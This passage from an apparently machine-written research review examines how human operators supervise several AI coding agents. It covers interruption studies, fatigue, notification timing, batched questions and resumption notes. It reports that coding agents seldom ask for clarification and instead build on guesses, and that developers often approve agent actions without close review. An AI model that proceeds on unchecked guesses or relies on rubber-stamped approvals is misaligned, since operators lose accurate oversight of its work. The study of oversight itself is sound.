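The calculation assumes that every agent stops after exactly 20 minutes and that all interventions are equally useful. Real agents stop at varying times, so two will sometimes need attention at once, and queues will form even with three agents. An operator who skims could keep supervising as many agents while giving them worse instructions.

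### When an extra agent is useless and when it is harmful

A fifth agent reduces the hourly total only if it makes the other four harder to return to. If R has stopped growing, the total stays the same, because the operator still spends seven minutes on each visit and makes the same number of visits per hour. Each task takes longer to finish, however, because each agent gets attention every 35 minutes instead of every 28.

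A fifth agent lengthens the operator's absence from the other four. If R keeps growing with time away, those four then take longer to understand, which lengthens every absence again. The rotation settles at a slower pace if there are few enough agents, as the table shows, but the equation has no solution with 11, because each round of visits adds more reading than the last and the operator keeps falling further behind.

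How long reorientation time keeps growing during an absence depends on why a longer absence makes an agent harder to return to. If the only reason is that the agent has produced more work to read, reorientation time stops growing when the agent stops working.

The amount the operator has to read grows for longer if the agent does not stop when it should. An agent that meets an unclear instruction may guess and build more work on the guess. This is probably common, since Baumann and colleagues found that coding agents seldom ask for clarification. The reading then keeps accumulating after the neglect time has run out, and some of it covers work that will have to be undone. It stops growing when the agent finishes its task.

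Changes elsewhere can also make a stopped agent harder to return to. If five agents work on one codebase and the operator accepts changes from four of them, the fifth agent's work may no longer fit the code around it. The operator then has to find out what has changed and whether the agent's question still makes sense. More agents produce more such changes, so adding an agent could be harmful even when every agent stops promptly. Agents working on separate projects would avoid this problem.

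Forgetting continues during any absence, but the laboratory evidence suggests that it slows down. To see how much this matters, replace the steady growth in the example with a logarithmic curve, the shape that Monk and colleagues found for short interruptions:

R = 1 + 0.66 × ln(1 + absence)

This also gives three minutes of reorientation after 20 minutes away. Output then falls only from 8.5 interventions an hour with four agents to 7.9 with eight. The time lost to forgetting also has a limit, because an operator who remembers nothing can reread the session from the beginning, which takes a fixed time once the agent has stopped.

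An operator whose agents stop promptly and work on unrelated projects is therefore likely to be close to the last column of the table, where an unnecessary fifth agent does little harm. An operator whose agents share a codebase and rarely stop to ask questions is closer to the column where output falls. Nobody has measured where real operators fall between these cases. Researchers could find out by timing how long operators take to reorient when they return to agents that have done the same amount of work but waited for different lengths of time. Extra agents would be mostly useless if longer waits added little to the reorientation time, and harmful if they added a lot.

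## Errors, shallow checking and fatigue after frequent switching

The fan-out equation has no term for the quality of instructions, so operators can seem to gain capacity by reading less. If the developer in the import example reorients in one minute instead of four, fan-out rises from 4.3 to 7.7, but the extra capacity is real only if the quick answers are as sound as the slow ones.

Suppose a bad instruction takes 30 minutes to find and undo. Reading for one minute instead of four saves three minutes, so skimming loses time overall if it leads to more than one extra bad instruction in ten. If a mistake takes only a minute to fix, skimming makes sense. No one seems to have measured how often operators' quick answers are wrong, but experiments on interruption show how such errors arise.

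### A few seconds away can be enough

*Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014) tested how short an interruption can be and still cause mistakes. The study's 300 students repeated a cycle of seven steps, whose order spelled UNRAVEL. Each step was a simple choice about a letter and a digit on the screen. For U, the student pressed a key to show whether a character was underlined or italic, and for R, whether it was red or yellow. Every screen could be used for any step, so students had to remember which came next.

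About every six steps, a box appeared and the student had to type in a short code before continuing. The code had four characters for 200 students and two for the other 100. Altmann and colleagues counted a sequence error whenever a student did a step that did not follow the previous one in the sequence.

| | Four-character code | Two-character code |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of interruption | 4.4 s | 2.8 s |
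| Sequence errors on the first step afterwards | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| Sequence errors on later steps | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Slowing on the first step | 0.3 s | None |

The interruptions made students lose their place, but when they chose the right step, they answered it as accurately as before. When they lost their place, they were most often only one step out, either repeating the step they had just done or skipping one.

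Fading memory can't fully explain this, because typing two characters took no longer than an ordinary step. Altmann and colleagues suggest that each step helps to bring the next to mind, and that even a moment's attention to something else disrupts this process. If so, a brief look at another session can make operators lose their place in the one they are working on, even if it refreshes their memory of the session they check, as the memory theory predicts. A developer who answers a quick question from the import agent halfway through reviewing three files might come back and approve the work after reading only two. Glancing at a status marker may do less harm than typing a code, but the experiment did not test this.

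The error rates are unlikely to carry over to operators, because the task was deliberately confusing and the researchers told students who scored above 90% to go faster. The more important finding is that the students hardly slowed down, so a study that only timed them would have shown almost no effect.

### When more time prevents errors

In earlier experiments, such as the simulated tank missions, interruptions usually slowed people down without causing more errors. Altmann and colleagues think this may be because those screens showed more information, so people could take time to work out where they had left off. The UNRAVEL screen had no such information. An agent session is more like the tank missions, since the trace contains much of what the operator needs. An operator who spends longer reading the trace should make fewer mistakes.

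*Recovering from an interruption* (2013) reports two experiments on the trade-off between resuming quickly and avoiding errors. Participants entered data in a fixed order of steps and were occasionally interrupted to do mental arithmetic. When a mistake would lose them a lot of time, they resumed more slowly and made fewer errors. In the second experiment, the computer made participants wait ten seconds after each interruption, during which they could look at the task but not act on it. They made significantly fewer errors on resuming. Most research on interruption counts a longer resumption lag as lost time, but in these experiments the extra time helped participants avoid errors.

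Ten seconds is long enough for someone to find their place in a form, but an agent session would take minutes. Blocking the operator from typing during that time would not ensure that they read the session.

Interruptions don't always worsen results. Williams and Drew had people search chest scans for nodules that can indicate lung cancer, and interrupted half of the searches with true-or-false sums. The interruptions mainly made the searches take longer. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* also reports no overall effect on the quality of people's choices. Its results suggested that people remembered part of what they had learned before the interruption and built on it.

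Writing seems more vulnerable to interruptions. In *Do Interruptions Affect Quality of Work?*, Foroughi, Werner and colleagues (2014) had 54 students each outline and write three essays, one interrupted during the outline, one interrupted during the writing and one uninterrupted. Both interrupted essays were significantly worse than the uninterrupted one.

One possible reason is that a scan stays on the screen, so people can make up for an interruption by looking again, whereas much of an unfinished essay exists only in the writer's head. Supervising an agent involves both kinds of material. The developer can reread the retry code, but the reason one bad line shouldn't stop the import may not be written down. If this is right, interruptions would mostly slow operators down when they check what an agent did, and worsen their judgement when they decide whether it was the right thing to do.

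### Working faster, with more stress

People can also make up for interruptions by hurrying. The best-known evidence is the email experiment in Gloria Mark's slides, mentioned earlier. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke asked 48 people, most of them German university students, to play a personnel manager returning from holiday to a full inbox. Each person answered three sets of 12 emails. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged with a question about every two minutes. The questions in one set were about personnel, and those in the other were about unrelated matters, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party. The times below exclude time spent on the interruptions.

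| | No interruptions | Questions about personnel | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to answer 12 emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Average number of errors | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort (1 to 20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

People finished about 10% sooner when the supervisor interrupted them. Their emails were only 4% to 7% shorter, so writing less probably doesn't explain all of the time saved. Mark and colleagues think people sped up because they expected to lose time. They add that reorienting after each question may still have taken extra time, which people made up by working faster.

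Interruptions therefore don't always slow work down, at least over 20 minutes. The experiment doesn't show whether people could keep up the pace for a whole day. It also provides little evidence about the quality of the work, because the errors were mostly typing and spelling mistakes. The researchers scored politeness too, but not how well each reply answered the question.

*Single and Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Completion Time* (Conard and Marsh, 2010) reports an experiment in which 110 students did a 100-piece jigsaw puzzle. Excluding time spent on the interruptions, uninterrupted students were 26% faster than those interrupted once and 30% faster than those interrupted four times. Stress was low even among students interrupted several times.

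The tasks may explain the difference. Someone in a hurry can write a shorter email, but can't finish a jigsaw without placing every piece. Checking an agent's work is more like writing an email, because operators can choose how much to read before approving it. Operators who feel they are falling behind can keep up by reading less, which will make their return times look better.

### What developers approve without a close look

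Many developers approve their agents' work without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September. Just over half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, but 69% of all respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up.

Agents also ask for permission to act, for example to run a command or read a file, and the effects may never appear in the code. Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven kinds of action. Among the careful code reviewers, 61% often approved at least one kind without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of these approvals are probably reasonable. The share of developers who often approved an action without close review was highest for using the internet and connected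 tools (36%) and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%).

Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were less careful than those who knew of none. Among those who knew of one, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

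The survey shows that keeping up with several streams of work is hard. Tracking changes across files, sessions or agents was among the most demanding of the ten supervision activities, and 58% rated it very or extremely demanding. Developers who found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks also tended to say that agents had made their work less satisfying. The correlation was moderate, at 0.34, and the cause could run in either direction, because people who dislike supervising may also find it more tiring. The survey does not show that switching between sessions causes shallow checking, since someone with a single agent may also tire of approving its requests.

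### The survey behind "AI brain fry"

*When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), a *Harvard Business Review* article, uses "AI brain fry" to mean mental fatigue from using or monitoring AI too much. The phrase spread through the business press in March 2026. The article draws on a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. Search Engine Journal dates the survey to January.

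Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) describes a survey that asked people whether they had ever experienced mental fatigue from using AI tools excessively, or from interacting with or overseeing them, "beyond one's cognitive capacity". Of those who used AI, 14% said yes. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* gives rates of 26% in marketing, 18% in software engineering and about 9% in management.

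Someone could answer "yes" to this question after a single bad afternoon. The question also names AI as the cause, so people who were tired for several reasons had to guess how much was due to AI. The 14% therefore shows that some people blame AI for their exhaustion, but not that they are more exhausted than they would be without it.

The survey's comparison between groups is more informative. People whose work involved a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than people whose work involved little. This fits the idea that supervising AI is tiring, but they may also have busier jobs. Brain fry was also linked to feeling that AI had increased one's workload, so the fatigue could come from doing more work as well as from supervising AI.

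The survey also found that people rated themselves as more productive with two AI tools than with one, slightly more productive again with three, but less productive with four. The survey counted tools, not agents, so this result doesn't show that a person can handle three agents, even though three was the most common number among the developers Long and colleagues interviewed. A developer with six sessions open in one coding product is using fewer tools than a marketer with a chatbot, an image generator, a note-taker and a writing assistant. People with four tools may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as having more kinds of work to do.

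*'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that some survey respondents said they made more small mistakes when they felt the fatigue it calls brain fry. The survey did not check anyone's work, so the link between fatigue and errors is based on self-reports. Of those with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of the others.

Two practitioners describe what this can feel like, although people who write publicly about their agents are hardly typical. Jozefiak (2026), in *I Have Unlimited Execution Now. My Attention Ran Out First*, describes months of running many agents, with more than 50 threads open on some days. The work was fast and satisfying, but after a week of it even a strategy game in the evening took too much mental energy. Francesco Bonacci, a software engineer and company founder quoted by Rogelberg, said that "the more you use it, the more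 fragmented your attention becomes," and described a pile of half-finished projects that a person is too overwhelmed to complete.

### Tiredness and lost skill

People recover from a tiring day, but extended use of AI might also have lasting effects. In their August 2026 position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that such use weakens the abilities people need to oversee AI. They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less its operator practises the work and follows what is going on, so the operator is least prepared when intervention is most needed.

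Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who delegate more to agents have fewer occasions to look for evidence, doubt an answer or compare alternatives, and so get worse at all three. Agents also ask for approval so often that people stop reading the requests closely and turn to shortcuts. For example, some of the experienced developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Because AI developers often train models on human feedback, feedback from people who have stopped checking properly could make the problem worse.

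The argument is plausible, but the paper presents no new data, and much of the evidence it cites comes from other uses of AI. For example, it cites a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker brain connectivity. Mitchell and colleagues describe that study as initial evidence.

The argument about lost skill also applies to heavy use of AI in general, so someone who supervises a single agent all day could lose practice too. Frequent switching would make the loss worse if it led operators to approve work without reading it, because reading is much of the practice they still get. An operator who reads carefully might improve, since they would see far more code than they could write. Fatigue should make operators miss more faults late in the day and wear off by the next morning, whereas an operator who has lost skill should miss faults even when rested.

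### Do agents make switching easier?

Agents probably make switching easier, because the work continues while the operator is away and the session keeps a written record of it.

Some developers' experience supports this. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% said that agents reduced their workload and 72% that agents reduced the mental effort of their tasks. Some of the developers Park and colleagues studied kept written material that helped them recover context. Many also had agents do the routine checking first and then reviewed the result themselves, because "agents and humans catch different types of errors".

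Others have found these methods limited. Long and colleagues interviewed developers who had their own ways of keeping track, but found them unreliable and exhausting. In *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a preliminary study of software professionals, 63 participants said AI made software harder to understand, control or maintain, and 59 described extra work. Only 13 reported no difficulty.

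Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents both said that agents reduced their workload and rated at least five of the ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Agents may make each switch easier but switching more frequent. If each return took half the effort but an operator made three times as many, the total effort would rise by 50%.

People may also take on more work when they use AI tools. Rogelberg describes an eight-month study in which University of California, Berkeley researchers found that AI tools increased workload and burnout at a US technology firm with 200 employees. An operator whose workload has grown in this way might blame switching for fatigue that comes from having too much to do.

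Surveys can't easily separate these explanations, but an experiment could by keeping the amount of work the same and varying the switching. Developers would review identical agent runs with planted faults. Some would finish reviewing one run before starting the next, while others would rotate among them. Half of each group would have a written record of progress.

If such records make switching easy, people who rotate with a record should find as many faults as people who finish one run at a time, take about as long and feel no more tired. If switching is still hard with a record, they should miss more faults, take longer or end up more tired, and the difference should grow with the number of switches. The researchers could extend the experiment to a full working day to measure fatigue. To measure loss of skill, they would have to test how people work without agents several months later and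 compare them with similar developers who had used agents less.

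## When to switch, when to wait and when to group requests

Operators have some control over when and how often they switch. They can finish a review before answering another agent, stay with one agent through a short run, or let questions collect and answer them together. Software can delay a notification until a better moment, and an agent can save up its questions. Most of these choices trade the operator's time against the agents' time.

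### Better and worse moments to interrupt

People divide their work into steps, and those steps into smaller ones, and they mostly agree on where each step ends. Researchers call these boundaries breakpoints. Someone who has just finished a step has little to keep in mind, so an interruption then should do less harm than one mid-step.

In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey tested this idea. They first had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and mark the boundaries between steps. Another 16 people then edited documents, summarised video clips and looked up publications on the web. In most trials, a news item filled the screen and the participant had to choose a headline for it. The experimenter sent some items at moments expected to be good for an interruption, such as just after the participant corrected a spelling mistake. Others came at moments expected to be bad,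 such as halfway through typing a correction, and the rest came at random moments.

Participants rated their annoyance 56% higher and their frustration 49% higher at the bad moments than at the good ones. Some of this was because a badly timed news item covered the video the participant was trying to watch. The timing had no reliable effect on how long the tasks took or on resumption lag.

A year later, Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, did find an effect on resumption lag. They had previously measured people's pupils, which widen with mental effort, during similar tasks. From those measurements, they picked the lowest-effort and highest-effort boundaries between steps in each task. Twelve people then planned routes, edited documents and sorted emails. On average, they took 2.1 seconds to resume after an interruption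 at a low-effort boundary, 6.7 seconds at a high-effort boundary and 5.7 seconds at a random moment.

Adamczyk and Bailey may have missed such differences because they stopped timing when the participant brought the task's window to the front, whereas Iqbal and Bailey kept timing until the first action towards the goal. Adamczyk and Bailey suspected that the cause was their software, which logged times only to the second. That is less likely, because such a log would still have shown a gap of more than four seconds.

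The high-effort moments were also boundaries between steps, so waiting for the end of just any step is not enough. In the route-planning task, the worst moment to interrupt people was just before they entered information in a table, while they still had it in mind. This fits Borst's account of the problem state, in which an interruption does the most harm when a person has intermediate results to lose.

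In *On the need for attention-aware systems*, Bailey and Konstan (2006) compared interrupting people during tasks with interrupting them between tasks. Fifty people did tasks of about 30 seconds, such as adding four numbers. Those interrupted during tasks took 3% to 27% longer to complete them than those who received the same interruptions between tasks. They also made twice as many errors and reported 31% to 106% more annoyance. The people interrupted between tasks had nothing to resume, which probably explains much of the difference. An operator who finishes with one agent before turning to the next gets the same benefit.

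### Holding back an agent's notice

In the early experiments, a person watched the participant's screen and decided when to interrupt. *Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) describes software that does this automatically and distinguishes three sizes of breakpoint. The last column of the table lists possible equivalents for someone supervising agents.

| Breakpoint | Programmer | Operator |
|---|---|---|
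| Fine | Stops editing and compiles the code | Finishes reading one function in an agent's changes |
| Medium | Moves to another file in the same project | Moves to another file in the same agent's changes |
| Coarse | Leaves programming for a media player | Sends the agent an instruction or a verdict |

Interruptions are less disruptive at larger breakpoints, but larger breakpoints occur less often. When a program has a notice to show, it therefore specifies which size of breakpoint Oasis should wait for and for how long, for example until the next medium breakpoint but no more than five minutes. If no suitable breakpoint comes, the notice appears when the time runs out.

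Oasis looks for breakpoints in the last 30 seconds of typing, clicks and window changes. In Iqbal and Bailey's tests for *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (2007), their statistical models detected breakpoints reasonably well but were worse than expected at distinguishing breakpoints of different sizes. Notices held until breakpoints still caused less frustration than immediate ones. Okoshi, Ramos and colleagues used a similar method on phones and reported a 33% reduction in mental load among 30 people over 16 days.

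Coarse breakpoints are easier to detect in software for supervising agents. The moments just after the operator sends an instruction or accepts a change are both coarse breakpoints, and the software can detect them without a statistical model.

In the import example, the developer noticed the agent's question halfway through reviewing the empty-list message. Saving the few seconds measured in the laboratory would not by itself justify keeping an agent waiting for minutes, but a developer who leaves a review half done also has to find their place again later. Suppose the review needs three more minutes, and finding their place later would take two. Finishing the review first keeps the import agent idle for three minutes and saves the developer two, which is probably worthwhile if other agents are also waiting for the developer. It would not be worthwhile with 20 minutes of review left, so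 a held notice needs a time limit.

Turning notices off altogether would be a mistake, because people would have to keep checking. In a two-week study by Iqbal and Horvitz (2010), office workers went without email notices for part of the time and preferred having them despite the interruptions. Operators have more reason to want notices, because a blocked agent does nothing until somebody sees that it is blocked.

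Bui and Evangelopoulos propose that a coding agent should send a message only if the expected benefit to the developer outweighs the disruption, and should otherwise deliberately stay silent. They reviewed public information about five coding agents and found no clear documentation that any of them makes this comparison, although companies may not describe everything their products do. Staying silent does little harm when an agent has only noticed untidy code, but an agent that cannot continue without an answer loses working time until it asks.

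### Staying with one agent through a short run

A developer can also avoid a switch by staying with the agent until it stops. Pu and colleagues studied the experience of staying through "micro-waits", which last from roughly 15 seconds to several minutes.

In an interview study, 12 engineers, designers and researchers described their two or three most recent waits for an agent. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the trace hard to follow, and watching felt like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work and seven to their phones or social media, which could absorb them for longer than they intended. Some tried to plan their next step, but they had to open another chat to write it down or ask a question, and that chat had no information about the current run.

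Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a second chat beside the agent's own chat in the same browser tab. Its language model receives the conversation, the trace and the unfinished work, so the user can ask about them during the run. Below the chat, Sidecar lists ideas worth exploring and decisions the agent made without being asked, such as a formula for how many dishes a party needs. Sidecar cannot change the agent's work, but the user can draft an instruction there and pass it to the agent later.

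Sixteen people from a large technology company tried Sidecar. Eight built small web applications and eight made short videos. Each did one task of about 15 minutes with Sidecar and another without it, in varying order. The researchers asked them to spend the waits as they normally would.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waits recorded | 56 | 63 |
| Median wait | 76 s | 72 s |
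| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 | 7 |
| "My attention drifted away from the task" (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Progress made while the agent worked (1 to 7) | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Sidecar clearly kept people on the agent's page, and the change in reported attention was also large and statistically reliable. Some people may still have been distracted, since one participant kept the page open while using a phone, and the tab figures don't include time in programs outside the browser.

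Mental demand rose just as reliably. Participants welcomed some of the extra thinking because it was about their own task. They also spent effort working out what the suggestions meant and how they related to the agent's work. One participant described following up a suggestion while the next was already appearing, and ending up in a "loop of thinking ahead". The tool was new to everyone and the tasks were short, so the extra demand might shrink with practice.

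There is less evidence that Sidecar helped people supervise. Six participants said it helped them discover unwanted decisions while the agent was still working, and one used a warning to stop a run early. But ratings of how well people understood the agent and how often they noticed choices they had not asked for did not reliably improve. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The researchers also did not grade the finished applications and videos, so it is unknown whether the extra engagement improved them.

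The experiment does not show that staying with one agent is better than rotating among several, because each participant had only one task. Those who left the page mostly went to things like email, shopping and messages. Four participants said they ran several agents in their normal work, but nobody had to do so in the study. Its main lesson for operators is that they can do useful work on the same task during a wait of about a minute, though that work is tiring too.

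### When rotating beats waiting

A simple calculation shows when an operator would get more done by switching agents than by waiting. Suppose every run lasts W minutes, and let R and I again stand for reorientation time and interaction time. Someone who stays with one agent needs no reorientation, so they complete an intervention every W + I minutes. Someone who rotates among enough agents always finds one waiting but has to reorient each time, so they complete one every R + I minutes. Rotating is therefore faster when reorienting takes less time than a run (R < W).

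If each run lasts 75 seconds and each instruction takes two minutes, an operator who stays with one agent completes about 18 interventions an hour. Rotating among agents allows only 10 an hour if reorientation takes four minutes, but 24 if it takes half a minute. When runs last 20 minutes, staying with one agent allows fewer than three interventions an hour, and rotating is much faster even with four minutes of reorientation.

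The calculation assumes that someone who stays understands everything the agent has done. This favors staying, because Pu and colleagues' interviewees found the traces hard to understand. But a person who stays can also prepare the next instruction during the run, which shortens I. They may also give better instructions, which the rule doesn't account for because it compares only how many instructions people give.

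Operators seldom know in advance how long a run will last. Pu and colleagues had a language model predict this from the first signs of activity, but its predictions were too inaccurate to use and tended to be too long. An operator can still avoid the worst mistakes by waiting about as long as reorientation would take, then leaving if the run hasn't finished. If reorientation takes four minutes and the run ends after three, staying was the right choice. If the run goes on for an hour, the operator loses four minutes waiting and four more on returning, twice the time lost by leaving at once. Without a forecast, no fixed waiting time can guarantee a lower ratio.

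### Showing how long a wait will last

A display could show people how long they have waited or how much longer they will wait. Tan and Nov (2026), in *Counting the Wait*, tested both displays online with 425 people. Participants answered 15 questions about pictures of coloured shapes, waited 10, 30 or 60 seconds, and answered 15 more. During the wait, one group saw the seconds elapsed, another saw the seconds remaining, and a third saw only a request to wait.

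People who saw the time remaining reported more frustration than those who saw the time elapsed (averages of 30.7 and 24.1 out of 100) and found the session slightly less pleasant. Yet the wait felt longest to people who saw no time at all, and reliably longer than to those who saw the time remaining. Neither the display nor the length of the wait had a reliable effect on how well people answered the second set of questions.

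We can learn little from the last result about returning to an agent. The wait fell between two sets of unrelated questions, so people had nothing to remember or catch up on. Tan and Nov also excluded 165 people who answered fewer than 80% of the questions, which may have removed some who drifted away during the wait and were slow to come back.

For agents, elapsed time is usually the only figure that can be shown accurately, because nobody knows how much of the run remains. The experiment suggests that showing it is at least the less irritating choice. It can also help operators follow the rule above, since they can see when waiting has taken as much time as a switch would. Tan and Nov's participants could not do something else while they waited, so the study does not show whether a timer leads people to switch tasks at better moments.

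### Answering several requests in one visit

Operators can also switch less often by dealing with more on each visit. If an agent asks two questions at separate times, the operator reorients and decides twice, which takes 2(R + I). If both questions arrive together, the operator reorients only once, which takes R + 2I and saves R. In the import example, where reorientation takes four minutes and each interaction takes two, the two questions take 12 minutes separately and 8 together.

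The price is usually the agent's time. If the second question will not be ready for another ten minutes, any work that depends on the first answer has to wait that long. Whether this is worthwhile depends on who is short of time:

- If other agents are already waiting for the operator, grouping wins. The four minutes go to another agent, and the one with the questions would probably have had to queue anyway.
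- If the operator has time to spare, separate questions win. The agent resumes sooner, and the operator gives up only minutes that no other agent needed.
- In between, grouping wins if the operator's saved time is worth more than the agent's lost time. To save four minutes by delaying an agent for ten, a minute of the operator's time has to be worth more than two and a half minutes of the agent's.

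The saving also depends on how far apart the questions are, because R is smaller after a short absence. If R is again one minute plus a tenth of the absence, grouping two questions five minutes apart saves the operator 1.5 minutes for five minutes of delay. Grouping two questions half an hour apart saves four minutes for 30 minutes of delay, a much worse rate. Agents should therefore group questions that arise close together and ask the others separately.

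Sometimes grouping requests has no drawback. At 2:20, the import agent could have foreseen its second question and asked what the import should report if the developer chose to skip the record. If the developer had chosen to abandon the import instead, they could have ignored the second question. An operator can encourage this by telling agents to list every question they can foresee before stopping. Agents can also continue work that does not depend on the answer, but an agent that misjudges what depends on it may build on a wrong guess.

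Software can also collect notices from several agents and show them together. If notices from three agents are grouped, an operator writing a design document has to leave it and find their place again only once instead of three times. They still have to reorient themselves in each of the three sessions, because understanding one agent's work seldom helps them understand another's.

### Agents that ration their questions

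An agent can also reduce the load on the operator by asking fewer questions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a fixed limit on the number of questions an agent can ask per task. They ran eight language models on customer-service tasks for shops, an airline and a telephone company. Another language model played the customer and revealed its preferences only when the agent asked. Without a limit, agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per conversation.

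The researchers measured the burden on the customer with a score they call user-attention cost. Each question adds one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if the agent didn't need to ask it. A language model rated both readability and need.

| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Task score lost, out of 100 | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
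|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 points | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 points | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 points | 80% |

Agents with a budget kept 86% to 94% of their total score, but this understates the effect of the limit, because they could earn much of that score without asking anything. The last column shows how much of the gain from asking remained. Agents allowed only one question lost about half of that gain. Just telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the cost by 16%.

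Two professional annotators, not real users, judged the burden by comparing 120 pairs of transcripts. In half of the pairs, both conversations had the same number of questions. For those pairs, the annotators found the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring in 75% of the answers that were not ties, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The scores therefore reflect what makes a conversation look tiring to a reader more than how it feels to answer an agent's questions in the middle of other work.

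The score also gives a message a lower readability rating when it contains several questions, although the message counts only once against the budget. That is reasonable for a customer who is already in the conversation, but it does not suit an operator who has to come back from another session. A longer message might take the operator a few more seconds to read, while a second visit could take minutes. A version of the score for operators would have to count reorientation time against each message.

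Coding agents may also ask too few questions. Claude Code rarely asked for clarification in the public logs described earlier, so a limit on questions would seldom take effect. In Zhang and colleagues' shopping tasks, even agents with no limit learned only 31% of the requirements that the simulated shoppers had not mentioned at first. Such agents need to ask better, and perhaps more, questions.

Some models asked much more useful questions than others. In the telephone-company tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points over asking none, while GPT-6 Astra asked only 1.6 and gained 31.9 points.

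Zhang and colleagues also had agents check each question against a record of the user's earlier answers and the facts found so far. The check reduced the demand on the user's attention by another 13%, with little drop in score. It removed 20% of the questions rated least valuable but only 5% of those rated most valuable. Without the record, the same check removed good and bad questions alike.

On research tasks, in which agents had to search for an answer and the user held up to 20 clues, budgets reduced the attention cost by only 16% and lowered the score by 3.1 points. None of the tasks involved programming, but a large change to unfamiliar code may be more like this open-ended search than like exchanging a pair of shoes. The budgets also exempted confirmations required by the system's rules, so a similar limit on coding agents would probably not reduce their many requests for permission.

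## Notes, change logs and dashboards that help a person catch up

Better timing and fewer questions reduce how often an operator has to return to an agent. To catch up faster on each return, the operator can write a note before leaving or use software that records what happens in the meantime and displays it afterwards. Researchers have tested both aids, but mostly on people doing work other than supervising agents.

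### A plan written before leaving

Leroy and Glomb (2018), in *Tasks Interrupted*, studied a short note they call a ready-to-resume plan. When interrupted, the person writes down where they were in the task and what they planned to do next (UW Bothell, *An ongoing study on the success of staying focused*, 2024). This takes about a minute (University of Washington, *Task interrupted a plan for returning helps you move on*, 2018).

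The plan reduces attention residue, or lingering thoughts about the previous task. Leroy and Glomb found more residue in people who expected to be short of time when they returned to the unfinished task. People who expected plenty of time found it easier to switch and did better on the interrupting task. Deadlines therefore seem to keep unfinished work on people's minds, although Leroy found in earlier experiments that they help people let go of finished work.

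Operators will often expect to be short of time, because other agents may be waiting by the time they return to a session.

Writing a plan reduced attention residue and improved performance on the interrupting task. People who wrote one also retained information better and made better decisions about complex information, according to the International Coaching Federation's *Making a Plan When Changing Tasks May Improve Focus, Lower Distraction*. The studies measured only the interrupting task, according to the same article. The researchers expected the plan to help with the first task too but did not test this.

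In the import example, before leaving the review of the empty-list message, the developer typed a line about what remained to check. The evidence suggests this line would help the developer think clearly about the import agent's question. The memory theory predicts it would also help the developer return to the review faster, but Leroy and Glomb's results do not show that.

A plan for an agent's session can go partly out of date. Suppose the developer had written at 2:00, "Retry limit is in the code. Next, check what happens to bad records." By 2:27 the agent had moved the limit, so the first sentence was wrong, but the second would still have led the developer straight to the faulty retry rule. An operator with time for only one line should therefore probably write down what they intend to check and let the software record the current state.

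Writing a plan for a full minute at each switch takes forty minutes a day for someone who switches forty times. If each return takes four minutes, the plan has to shorten it by a quarter to save the time spent writing, unless clearer thinking about the next session makes up the difference. Nobody appears to have tested whether a single line works as well as a full plan.

### Notes that nobody reads

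The operator also has to see a note at the right time. Parnin and Rugaber (2012), in *Programmer Information Needs after Memory Failure*, describe how programmers leave "TODO" comments in their code, which many development environments collect in a list. But nothing prompts the programmer to open the list.

Parnin and Rugaber distinguish two ways people fail to act on an intention. In a monitor failure, the person doesn't notice that the moment to act has come, for example because they have stopped checking whether a busy colleague is free again. In an engage failure, the person overlooks a reminder in plain view, as often happens with sticky notes. They propose "smart reminders" that would detect the awaited event and prompt the programmer with varying insistence. They built a prototype, but they base their case for it on memory research and earlier observations of programmers, not on a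 test of the reminders.

Such reminders should be easier to build for agents than for colleagues, because software can detect when an agent stops. The alert could include the operator's note, so that the operator would see "check what happens to bad records" together with the agent's question. That would deal with both failures, since the note would appear only when needed and where the operator was already looking.

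Parnin and Rugaber also explain why programmers flip through open tabs to find the right one. A tab usually shows only a file name, and its position keeps changing, so programmers have little to remember it by. Windows for agent sessions also tend to look alike, and each could show the operator's last instruction to distinguish it from the others.

### Records of a programmer's own work

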